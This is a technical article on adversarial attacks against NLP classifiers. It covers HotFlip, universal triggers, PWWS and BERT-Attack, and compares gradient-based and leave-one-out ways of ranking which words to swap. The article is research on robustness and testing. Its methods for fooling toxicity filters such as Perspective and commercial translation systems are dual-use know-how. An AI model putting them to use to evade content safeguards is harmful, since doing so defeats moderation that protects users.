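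The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when the wrong answer needed a confidence of at least 0.9. When the required confidence was 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Greedy search did worse, especially when the required confidence was high, and an attacker who tried random character changes without gradients also succeeded less often.

People could still read the news items that HotFlip altered. Crowd workers classified 600 items, half of them altered, with a median accuracy of 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

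When limited to flips, HotFlip succeeded 98.16% of the time on the full test set. Ebrahimi and colleagues then retrained the classifier and attacked it again. Training on texts altered by HotFlip's own flips reduced the success rate to 69.32%, while training on shifted embeddings, which don't correspond to any real text, reduced it only to 87.43%. To save time during training, they applied all of HotFlip's flips at once from a single gradient, without the beam search. They think this weaker attack is the main reason the retrained model remained so easy to fool.

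The word-level test was much smaller. It used a convolutional network trained on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and the attack could replace a word only under strict constraints:

- The two words' embeddings had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
- The two words had to be the same part of speech.
- The word couldn't be a stop word.
- The replacement couldn't be another form of the same word, such as "films" for "film".

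With one or two replacements per sentence, Ebrahimi and colleagues found successful attacks for only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly. Some of these attacks expose a real weakness. For example, the model's answer changed when "good" was replaced with "terrific" in a sentence that calls "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The new word praises the name more strongly, but the sentence still insults the film. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that successful attacks are too rare to be much of a threat to word-level models.

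HotFlip's 2% success rate is due to its constraints at least as much as to its use of the gradient. TextFooler has much higher success rates, but its constraints are much looser and it was tested on different victim models, so we can't conclude that it searches better than HotFlip.

TextAttack's recipe for the word-level attack differs from the original in how it chooses swaps. It keeps the similarity threshold, the part-of-speech rule and the beam of ten, and limits the attack to two words. But for each text, the code takes only the highest-scoring swap from the whole vocabulary, then checks it against the similarity and part-of-speech constraints. That swap will seldom be a close synonym, so the constraints probably reject most swaps. Since each text produces at most one new text, the beam never holds more than one. Ebrahimi and colleagues seem to have chosen among the swaps that satisfied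 the constraints, so a low success rate with this recipe would be weak evidence of how well their method works.

Another library, OpenAttack, has an attack called HotFlip that uses the victim's predictions and probabilities but not its gradients. A result labelled "HotFlip" may therefore come from a score-based attack.

Researchers still use the original idea as a test. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies single HotFlip-guided swaps to models that score texts, such as the retrievers in search systems. A model fails if the altered text scores higher than the original.

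### Shortlisting by gradient, then checking

An attacker can correct many of the estimate's mistakes by using it only to shortlist swaps, then running the model on each one to find the true loss. In the two-number example, a shortlist of two would contain (1.2, 0.1) and (1.5, 0.9). Two forward passes would show that the true increases in loss are 0.3 and 0.8, so the attacker would pick the second candidate, which a shortlist of one would have missed.

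Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, did this with the 50 best candidates at each position. They report that a shortlist of at least ten was "critical to achieving strong results". For a twenty-word sentence, 50 candidates per position means up to 1,000 forward passes per round. The plain estimate needs one, and an exact search of a 50,000-word vocabulary needs about a million. Their attack minimizes the loss instead of maximizing it, because they compute the loss on the wrong output the attacker wants.

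*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar method to search for a few words that cause errors when added to any text. The program averages the gradient over a batch of texts, shortlists candidates for each position, and uses a beam search to compare them by their true loss on the batch. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced an LSTM's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search excluded sentiment words, since adding one such as "awful" could make a negative prediction reasonable.

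In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured how much it helps to check candidate flips by running the model. They flipped characters in abusive comments until a classifier no longer rated the comments as toxic. Their HotFlip+ attack uses gradients to discard weak flips, then runs the model on the rest, with a beam size of three. The table compares it with plain HotFlip. The middle column leaves out the roughly 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities and need many flips.

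| Search | Flips needed, all comments | Flips needed, 85% of comments | Time per attack (plain HotFlip, beam of 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| Plain HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| Plain HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

For most comments, a wider beam barely helped, while checking the true loss saved about half a flip. HotFlip+ took almost three times as long per attack as plain HotFlip with a beam of ten. The extra time is worthwhile if the attacker cares more about making fewer visible changes than about speed.

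Both groups also used gradients against systems whose parameters they couldn't see. Wallace, Stern and Song trained copies of commercial translation systems on the systems' own output, attacked the copies, and sent the altered sentences to the originals. In April 2020, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence made Google's system output "22°C" in the German translation. Gil and colleagues trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices, which made the attack 19 to 39 times faster. Google's Perspective service, which rates comments for toxicity, stopped labelling 42% of the altered comments as toxic.

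### Ranking words by the length of the gradient

An attack that takes its replacements from a synonym list or thesaurus can use the gradient just to decide which word in the input to replace first. It doesn't need a score for every word in the vocabulary.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, showed why an attacker might want to decide where to edit separately from how to edit. They first applied the fast gradient sign method directly to the characters of a text about a Suzuki motorcycle. This changed the classifier's output but made the text unreadable. They then used the gradient to find the phrases that mattered most to the prediction, and chose the edits by other means. Because the model read characters, they marked the 50 characters with the largest gradient entries, counted a word as "hot" if it contained at least three of them, and joined neighbouring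 hot words into phrases.

Some of their edits were common misspellings. Writing "flim" for "film" in one text changed the prediction from "film" (99.6%) to "company" (99.0%). They also inserted words typical of the target class, which they found by collecting the hot phrases of the training texts. Adding "historic" to a description of the Ugandan stock exchange made the classifier label it a building.

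Later attacks usually measure a word's importance by the length, or norm, of its gradient:

$$I(w_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert$$

The L1 norm measures a vector's length by adding up the absolute values of its numbers, while the L2 norm measures its straight-line length. According to Roth and colleagues, the L2 norm is the common choice. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) uses the L1 norm in A2T, an attack designed to produce training examples quickly.

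The choice of norm can change the ranking. A word with gradient (2, −1) has an L1 norm of 3 and an L2 norm of about 2.24. A word with gradient (2.4, 0) has a norm of 2.4 under both. The first word therefore ranks higher under L1, and the second ranks higher under L2.

Both norms estimate how much the loss could rise if the embedding were free to move, regardless of which words are actually available. The L2 norm is the steepest rise per unit of distance. The L1 norm is the estimated rise when every number in the embedding moves by one unit in whichever direction increases the loss, as in the fast gradient sign method.

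Suppose that the word with gradient (2, −1) has only one synonym, at (0.5, 0.2). The estimate for that swap is −0.7, so it would help the classifier. Another word has a gradient of only (0.5, 0.5), but its one synonym is shifted from it by (1, 1), which gives an estimate of 1.0. Gradient-norm importance ranks the first word above the second under either norm, while HotFlip would choose the second. Roth and colleagues say the drawback of gradient-norm importance is that it ignores the gradient's direction, though they still consider the method a sound rule of thumb.

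Ranking words by gradient takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the text's length, while ranking them by deletion takes a forward pass for each word. The attacker still has to query the model to test replacements, so the whole attack speeds up by much less than the ranking does. In Yoo and Qi's test, switching TextFooler to a gradient ranking roughly halved its running time. The white-box version of *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) also ranks words by the derivatives of the predicted class's confidence, then chooses each edit by its exact effect on that confidence.

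### Words that the model splits into pieces

BERT and similar models split less common words into pieces called sub-words, each with its own embedding and gradient. An attack that replaces whole words has to combine these gradients into one score per word. Yoo and Qi say they average over a word's sub-words, as do Yoo and colleagues, but averaging the gradient vectors can give a very different score from averaging their lengths.

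TextAttack averages the gradient vectors of a word's pieces and takes the L1 norm of the result, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel out. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which uses word importance to detect altered texts, instead adds up the L2 norms of the pieces' gradients. Its stated reason is that complex words should contribute in proportion.

The difference is largest in a case like the following, where a word has two pieces with gradients (2, −1) and (−2, 1).

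| Way of combining the pieces | Importance of the word |
|---|---|
| Average the vectors, then take the L1 norm | 0 |
| Take the L1 norms, then average them | 3 |
| Take the L2 norms, then add them | 4.47 |

The first method would rank this word last, even though the loss is sensitive to both of its pieces. Under the third, a word gains importance by having more pieces, so rare and long words tend to rank higher. TextAttack's code also gives a score of 0 to any word that has no matching piece in the model's input.

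## How does an attacker with only queries rank words?

An attacker who can't compute gradients can measure how much a word matters by removing it from the text and querying the victim model again. The change in the model's score is the word's leave-one-out importance. Attacks differ in what they put in the word's place, and PWWS also tests real substitutes before ranking the words. All of these attacks need score-based access.

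### Erasing words to explain a model

The method began as a way to explain models. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from a network's input and measured how much the loss on the correct label grew. If $S$ is the loss on the full text and $S_{\setminus w}$ the loss without the word $w$, the word's importance is

$$I(w) = \frac{S_{\setminus w} - S}{S}$$

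The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the paper's scores fit this version. In the example sentence "the acting is superb and funny", the probability of "positive" is 0.95, so the loss is 0.051. Erasing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.60 and raises the loss to 0.511, which gives the word a score of 9.0. "Funny" scores 4.6 and "acting" 0.4. Ranking the words by the drop in probability gives the same order, because within one text both measures depend only on the probability after the erasure.

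Li, Monroe and Jurafsky tested three networks on film-review sentences with five labels, from very negative to very positive. They averaged each word's score over all the test sentences that contain it.

| | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | LSTM reading in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.3% | 50.1% | 52.6% |
| "wonderful" | 0.70 | 3.29 | 9.52 |
| "worst" | 0.97 | 4.70 | 7.74 |
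| "hated" | 4.34 | 3.51 | 6.56 |
| "disaster" | 0.02 | 3.36 | 3.73 |

The more accurate networks were more sensitive to most sentiment words. The paper's explanation is that an LSTM's gates control which information it keeps, which helps it focus on such words. But part of the gap may come from the formula, which gives a confident network a higher score for the same drop in probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 9.5, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.71 scores only 0.5.

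Some words scored below zero, meaning the network did better without them. For example, erasing "revelatory" from the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" cut the loss by 90%. An attack that ranks words this way leaves such words until last.

The same paper also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every combination takes too long, so a second network learned which words to remove, earning a larger reward for changing the label with fewer removals. This is close to an attack, but the paper notes that adversarial examples are usually very similar to real inputs, unlike a review with its key words missing.

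Attackers kept the measurement but had to change how they erase words. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes the original method as setting the erased word's value to zero inside the model. An attacker with query access alone can only send text, so they must delete the word or replace it.

### Deleting the word or covering it

The simplest option is to delete the word, as TextFooler does. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, score each deletion by the drop in probability alone, without TextFooler's extra term for label changes. Their attack can replace the top-ranked words and also insert new words next to them, which they reason changes the context of those words. TextAttack's recipe for TextBugger also ranks words by deletion. Deletion works on any classifier that accepts text, because the attacker doesn't need to know how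 the model represents a missing or unknown word.

Gao and colleagues instead replace the word with the "unknown" token, in what they call the Replace-1 score. Since a black-box attacker can't use the gradient to estimate the effect of a swap, they measured it directly:

$$\mathrm{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_n)$$

Testing every possible replacement $x_i'$ would take too many queries, so this method always uses the unknown token, which also makes the comparison between words fair. This suits DeepWordBug particularly well because its misspellings turn words into unknown tokens, so the query that scores a word also tests the edit the attack would make. In a synonym attack, the unknown token only stands in for the real replacement.

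With the fixed-dictionary models of 2018, an attacker could produce an unknown token by typing a nonsense word. BERT splits most nonsense words into pieces in its vocabulary, so the attacker would have to type the special token's own name, and a commercial service might treat that as ordinary text.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, cover the word with the mask token, which marks a hidden word that BERT had to guess during its original training. Their score is

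$$I(w_i) = o_Y(X) - o_Y(X_{w_i \to \text{mask}})$$

where $o_Y$ is the correct label's logit, the raw score that goes into softmax. They keep only a set percentage of the highest-ranked words, to limit how much of the text the attack can change.

Logits and probabilities can rank words differently, because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose a review has logits of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", which makes the probability of "positive" 0.82. Masking word A changes the logits to 1.5 and 0.5, and masking word B changes them to 1.8 and 1.6. The "positive" logit drops by 0.5 for A and only 0.2 for B. But B is the better word to attack, because masking it lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.55, while masking A lowers it only to 0.73. If a service returns only probabilities, the attacker has to rank words by those.

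Papers and software don't always distinguish between these scores. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes its score as the effect of removing a word but defines it using the mask token. TextAttack's recipe for BERT-Attack quotes the mask formula but ranks words with the unknown token, so results from that recipe don't test the ranking in the original paper.

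The BeamAttack paper also tests LIME, an explanation method that makes many altered versions of a text and fits a simple model to the victim's outputs. LIME can take thousands of forward passes per text (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*). Deleting or masking words one at a time takes only about one query per word.

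### Scoring a word from the text before or after it

Gao and colleagues designed two more scores with recurrent networks in mind, since these read a text in order. The temporal head score compares the text up to and including a word with the text that stops just before it:

$$\mathrm{THS}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_i) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This ignores everything that comes later. In "not funny", for example, "not" may have little effect until the network reads "funny". The temporal tail score therefore starts at the word and reads to the end:

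$$\mathrm{TTS}(x_i) = F(x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

The combined score is $\mathrm{THS} + \lambda\,\mathrm{TTS}$, where the attacker chooses the weight $\lambda$. The table shows the calculation for the example sentence, using invented probabilities and $\lambda = 1$.

| Word | Head score | Tail score | Combined | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.76 − 0.52 = 0.24 | 0.94 − 0.66 = 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
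| funny | 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20 | 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The last word's head score always equals its deletion score, because the text that stops before the last word is the full text with that word deleted. For a word in the middle, neither the head score nor the tail score measures its effect with both its left and right context in place.

Gao and colleagues note that a recurrent network can produce all the head scores in a single forward pass, since it can give an output after each word. But a service normally returns only the final output, so an outside attacker has to send each opening of the text as a separate query. A single pass also fails for the bidirectional LSTM they attacked. Half of that network reads the text backward, so cutting the text short changes the computation for every remaining word.

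### PWWS: testing the substitutes before ranking

Leave-one-out importance measures how much the model relies on a word. It doesn't measure how far an attacker can exploit that reliance, because the word may have no synonym that does any damage. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, put both quantities into one score. Their attack, known as PWWS, begins with the word's saliency, which is its unknown-token score:

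$$S_i = P(Y \mid X) - P(Y \mid X_{w_i \to \text{unknown}})$$

They take this measure from the research on erasure. The attack then tries every candidate for the word in the original text, one at a time, and keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most. If $L_i$ is the word's candidate set, the largest drop is

$$\Delta P_i^* = \max_{w' \in L_i} \big[ P(Y \mid X) - P(Y \mid X_{w_i \to w'}) \big]$$

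The final score multiplies this drop by a softmax of the saliencies:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

PWWS sorts the words by $H_i$ and goes down the list, replacing each word with its already chosen substitute, until the label changes. It skips words that have no candidates.

Suppose that the only allowed substitute for "superb" in the example sentence is "excellent", which lowers the probability of "positive" only from 0.95 to 0.92, and that replacing "funny" with "comical" lowers it to 0.80. Suppose also that the saliencies equal the deletion scores, that "the", "is" and "and" have a saliency of zero, and that "acting" has no candidate substitutes.

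| Word | Saliency | Softmax weight | Best substitute | Largest drop | $H_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 0.213 | excellent | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| funny | 0.20 | 0.183 | comical | 0.15 | 0.028 |
| acting | 0.02 | 0.153 | none | none | skipped |

PWWS starts with "funny". TextFooler would start with "superb", and replacing it would lower the probability by only 0.03. If "splendid" were also allowed as a replacement for "superb" and gave a probability of 0.70, the largest drop for "superb" would be 0.25 and its PWWS score would be 0.053, so PWWS would rank "superb" first.

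The ranking mostly follows the drop in probability $\Delta P_i^*$ that each word's best substitute causes, and depends less on the saliency $S_i$. The softmax denominator is the same for every word, so the order depends only on $e^{S_i} \Delta P_i^*$. A word with twice the drop of another ranks higher unless its saliency is lower by more than 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and saliencies seldom differ by that much. The softmax also keeps every weight positive. If the attack multiplied by the saliency itself, a word with a negative saliency and a negative drop would get a positive score, even though changing it helps the classifier.

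In one example from Ren and colleagues, PWWS got a negative film review classified as positive with a single change, putting "7" into the reviewer's rating of "1/10". Ranking by saliency alone led to 16 replacements in the same review, including "nozzle" for "nose". The order of replacement can therefore matter a lot, but changing a rating can also change the review's actual verdict.

PWWS uses queries to get this information before it replaces any word. The table shows the number of queries needed just to rank the words in a text with $W$ words and $T$ candidates per word, with $T = 10$.

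| Ranking | Formula | 20 words | 215 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, unknown token or mask token | $1 + W$ | 21 | 216 |
| Head and tail scores combined | $2W$ | 40 | 430 |
| PWWS | $1 + W + WT$ | 221 | 2,366 |

After ranking, PWWS needs only one query per replacement, because it has already chosen the substitutes. Three changes to the twenty-word review take 224 queries in total, compared with 51 when the attack ranks by deletion. The published algorithm also scores every word, even if a trial substitution changes the label before scoring is finished.

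The version of PWWS in TextAttack's *Greedy Word Swap with Word Importance Ranking* differs slightly from the paper's. It multiplies each word's softmax weight by one minus the correct label's probability after the substitution, instead of by the drop from the original probability. This adds 0.05 to every word's second factor if the text starts at 0.95, and 0.40 if it starts at 0.60. The larger addition makes the second factors proportionally closer to each other, so saliency has more influence on the order.

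### Why deletion and masking can give different orders

Deleting "not" from "this film is not funny" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Masking it leaves a gap that could hold "not", "very" or "quite". The classifier's score will probably change more after the deletion, so "not" may rank first by deletion but lower by masking. Deletion also shortens the text and brings the word's neighbours together, while masking keeps every other word in place.

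Both methods usually produce texts unlike those in the classifier's training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves "This movie great". A fixed placeholder can cause the same problem. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, a filler normally used to make texts equal in length, the probability fell to 0.890. Kim and colleagues blame the unnatural text for this drop of 0.089, which would usually be read as the comma's contribution to the prediction.

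Unnatural text doesn't always lower a model's confidence. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word as long as the prediction stayed the same. Often only one word was left, and the models were still about as confident as before. A leave-one-out score can therefore be too high or too low, and the ranking can change because the error differs from word to word.

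To fix this, Kim and colleagues fill the gap with real words. They use BERT to estimate how likely each word is to appear there, then average the classifier's probabilities, weighted by those likelihoods. In 500 explanations, neutral words received an average score of 0.053 this way, compared with 0.175 when a zero value replaced them. But the method takes a query for every plausible word at every position. PWWS also tests real words, but it selects the most damaging one instead of averaging over them.

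Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparison because it doesn't appear while a classifier is being trained for its task. Hase and colleagues tested it. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on SNLI and on film-review sentences, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how much accuracy fell. Using the mask token was one of the two methods that reduced accuracy least. The other, which blocks the model's attention to the removed tokens, isn't available to an attacker who can only send text. Deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the film reviews by up to 4.72 points more than the best method did.

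This is a reason to prefer masks when attacking BERT-like models, though not a strong one. Leave-one-out scoring removes one word at a time, less than half a percent of a 215-word review, and the experiment compared accuracies, not word rankings.

Hase and colleagues also explain why the placeholder's effect can be arbitrary. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking any of these one-word texts produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output for that input depends largely on chance details of training, such as its random starting parameters. Two copies of a classifier trained from different starting parameters could therefore agree on every real text and still give different leave-one-out scores.

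Hase and colleagues trained BERT on both complete SNLI texts and texts with tokens missing. Accuracy on the reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. This supports the view that unfamiliar input causes much of the disagreement. But an attacker can't retrain the victim model, so their ranking will depend partly on what they put in place of each removed word.

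## Why do gradients and leave-one-out scores disagree?

Gradient-norm and leave-one-out scores can disagree because the norm measures the steepest possible rate of change near a word's current embedding, while leave-one-out measures the actual effect of removing the word. Either score can mislead an attacker who plans to swap in a synonym. The swap moves the embedding much further than the tiny step a gradient describes, and the direction towards the synonym may be quite different from the direction of removal.

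### From erasing a word to a gradient

Let $f(e)$ be the probability of the predicted class as a function of one word's embedding $e$, with the other words fixed, and let $g$ be its gradient. (The loss is $-\log f$, so its gradient is $-g/f$, which ranks the words of a text in the same order.) Erasing the word by setting its embedding to zero is a shift of $-e$, and the Taylor expansion gives

$$f(e) - f(0) = g \cdot e - \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} H e + \dots$$

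where $H$ is the Hessian of $f$. The first term, the dot product of gradient and embedding, is a common estimate of leave-one-out importance called gradient × input. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* used this estimate to choose which words to remove, because it picked the same words as trying every deletion. But those were the least important words, and an attacker needs the most important ones.

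If the attacker masks the word instead of zeroing it, the estimate becomes $g \cdot (e - e_{\text{mask}})$, which is HotFlip's formula with the mask token as the replacement. Deleting the word doesn't fit the formula exactly, because it also moves every later word one place to the left.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an exact formula for erasing a single input number. It carries over to a whole embedding:

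$$f(e) - f(0) = e \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla f(\alpha e)\, d\alpha$$

The effect of erasing a word is its embedding multiplied by the average gradient on the straight line from zero to that embedding. Gradient × input uses only the gradient at the embedding itself, so the two agree if the gradient is constant along the line. This was nearly the case for a very shallow network that Ancona and colleagues trained on IMDB reviews. Each word contributed to that network's output almost independently of its context.

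The gradient norm drops more information. The dot product can be written as

$$g \cdot e = \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The norm keeps $\lVert g \rVert$ and discards the other two factors. Take a classifier that averages the embeddings of $n$ words and multiplies the result by a fixed vector $w$. The gradient of its score is $w/n$ at every position, so "superb" and "the" have the same norm and the attacker gets no ranking at all. Zeroing a word changes the score by $w \cdot e / n$, which does separate them. The equal norms would be reasonable if the attacker could put any word anywhere, since every position would then be equally useful. They are no help to an attacker who is limited to synonyms.

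Ancona and colleagues call these local and global measures, and illustrate them with a formula for the future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The local measure favours the second investment, because each extra dollar there returns about ten times as much. The global measure favours the first if someone has put $100,000 into it and only $1,000 into the second, because the first then accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. They name adversarial perturbations as a use for local measures. Local measures suit attacks on pixels better than attacks on words, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word.

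### A word with more evidence than the model needs

Suppose a classifier adds up the positive evidence $s$ in a review but ignores anything above 1:

$$P = \mathrm{sigmoid}(5\min(s,1) - 2), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

One word contributes $s = 2$, the others contribute nothing, and the probability of "positive" is 0.95. Making the word slightly weaker would not change this probability, so the gradient is 0 and the gradient method ranks the word last. Deleting the word lowers the probability to 0.12, so leave-one-out ranks it first. The output is saturated, meaning that small changes to the input don't affect it.

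Leave-one-out seems clearly better here, but its advantage depends on the available substitutes.

| In the word's place | Evidence $s$ | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| The original word | 2 | 0.95 |
| A close synonym | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| A weaker word | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| A much weaker word | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.12 |

The label changes only when $s$ falls below 0.4. If the constraints allow only close synonyms, the zero gradient is the better guide, and an attacker who trusts the deletion score will waste queries on this word. The deletion score is the better guide if the constraints allow much weaker words.

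The gradient ranking goes wrong when some words saturate part of the network and others don't. High confidence alone doesn't cause this problem, because in a two-class model a probability close to 1 shrinks all the gradients by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

### Two words that do the same job

Now suppose two words contribute 1 each, so the total is again 2 and the probability is 0.95. The gradient is 0 for both words. Deleting either one leaves $s = 1$, which still gives 0.95, so both leave-one-out scores are 0 as well. Deleting both lowers the probability to 0.12 and flips the label.

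Neither ranking separates these words from "the" or "and". Even if TextFooler reached them early, it would keep them, because replacing only one with a word worth 0.1 leaves the probability at 0.95. Replacing both would lower the probability to 0.27.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) splits a network's output into the effect each input has alone and the effects that arise only from combinations of inputs. Here each word alone raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.95, an effect of 0.83. Together they raise it no further, so the interaction between them is −0.83. Erasing one word measures its own effect plus every interaction it takes part in, so each word's leave-one-out score is 0.83 − 0.83 = 0.

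When words reinforce each other, erasure counts their interaction several times. Deng and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a study room by the score $3 \cdot \text{book} + 2 \cdot \text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. Erasing the book lowers the score by 5, and erasing either the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2. The three drops add up to 9, although the total score is only 5.

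An attacker computes the gradient at the full text, where the other words are present, so it can include a word's interactions with them. In the study-room example, the gradient for the book is 3 + 2 = 5, the same as its erasure score. Interactions between words therefore don't make the two scores differ unless the output also changes nonlinearly as the one word changes. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, describe gradient × input as counting only an input's own first-order effect.

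The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides each interaction equally among the words involved. It would give both words in the review example a score of 0.42. Computing it exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the words, which is about a million queries for a twenty-word text. Testing only the deletion of each pair of words takes 190 queries for a twenty-word text, but 23,005 for a 215-word review.

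Ancona and colleagues measured how well the scores of individual features predict the effect of removing several features together. In every experiment, leave-one-out scores predicted this effect less accurately as more features were removed. In a test on a handwritten digit, removing pixels in order of their leave-one-out scores lowered the output fastest at first. After about 20 pixels, the order given by Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a blank input, lowered it further. Leave-one-out scores are therefore probably more useful for attacks that change one or two words than for attacks that change a dozen.

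### A useful direction that erasure doesn't test

The gradient norm does better than leave-one-out when the change that damages the score is in a different direction from erasing the word. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the model's score for "positive" is three times the first number, so the gradient is (3, 0) everywhere. A word at (0, 1) has a gradient norm of 3, but its dot product with the gradient is 0, so zeroing the word doesn't change the score.

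If the word has a synonym at (−1, 1), swapping it in lowers the score by 3. Leave-one-out would have ranked this word at the bottom, while the gradient norm would have ranked it near the top. But the norm doesn't depend on where the synonyms lie. It would still be 3 if the only synonym were at (1, 1), and swapping that one in would raise the score by 3.

The gradient norm also has no sign, so it can't separate words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. Ancona and colleagues excluded the absolute gradient from their comparison for this reason. But the missing sign may sometimes help an attacker. Leave-one-out ranks "revelatory" last in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance", yet replacing it with a word that the classifier scores as more positive might still flip the label. The gradient norm can rank "revelatory" high enough for the attack to try such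 a replacement.

### Does adding curvature repair the gradient?

Li and colleagues, who developed the erasure scores that attackers later adopted, criticised gradient-based explanations for assuming that the output is a linear combination of the inputs. The next term of the Taylor expansion relaxes that assumption. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* derives it for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many regions of its input space, and the Hessian of the loss there is

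$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

Here $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, and the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores. The paper proves that if there are many classes and the model gives one of them a probability near 1, the Hessian has a single dominant direction, nearly parallel to the gradient. Adding the Hessian then barely changes which inputs look important.

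Tests on 1,000 images with a 1,000-class network agreed with the proof. The two kinds of explanation were close at high confidence but differed considerably at low confidence. The paper does not establish what happens with few classes, as is usual in text classification.

For two classes, the formula gives a short answer. Let $d$ be the difference between the two class-score gradients, and let $p$ now be the probability of the predicted class. The gradient and Hessian of the loss are

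$$g_J = -(1-p)\,d, \qquad H = p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}$$

They are parallel at any level of confidence, so within one linear region the gradient ranks all possible swaps correctly, even if it gets the size of their effects wrong. Ranking errors come from swaps that cross into another region.

The saturation example is a crossing of this kind. At $s = 2$, the gradient, the Hessian and every higher derivative are 0, so a Taylor expansion of any order would miss the 0.83 drop in probability that deletion causes. The image results provide little evidence about this problem because they compare two approximations made at the same point. BERT's output can flatten out in the same way, although BERT isn't made of exactly linear regions.

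### Neither score tests an ordinary text

Deleting words creates texts unlike the model's training data, and a model can stay confident even when few words are left. In one example from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removing the least important word reduced the reading-comprehension question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

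The reduced questions had 2.27 words on average. For SNLI, the program shortened only the second sentence of each pair, leaving an average of 1.50 words. People could no longer do the tasks reliably. Their score on the reading questions fell from 80.58 to 31.72, and their accuracy on SNLI pairs in which one sentence follows from the other fell from 76.40% to 27.66%.

The paper attributes this to overconfidence, because training teaches a model to answer but not to lower its confidence when the input makes no sense. Further training that rewarded uncertainty on the reduced texts raised the average length of the reduced reading questions to 4.97 words without hurting accuracy on normal questions. A small drop in confidence after deleting a word may therefore reflect only the model's overconfidence on broken text.

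For an attacker, a low score is correct when a word has little effect on the model's prediction, even if any human reader would need that word. But the scores are also unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Gradients also have the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) notes that a gradient describes the model's behaviour in the space between real texts, at inputs the model can never receive. The thesis concludes that gradient explanations lack a theoretical justification for text, though it accepts that behaviour near a point sometimes indicates behaviour further away. Its own method replaces the word being scored with likely words from a language model, much as Kim and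 colleagues do. An attacker using this method could overlook words that are easy to guess from context, because most of the replacements are the word itself and the score is therefore near zero.

### How far the rankings agree in practice

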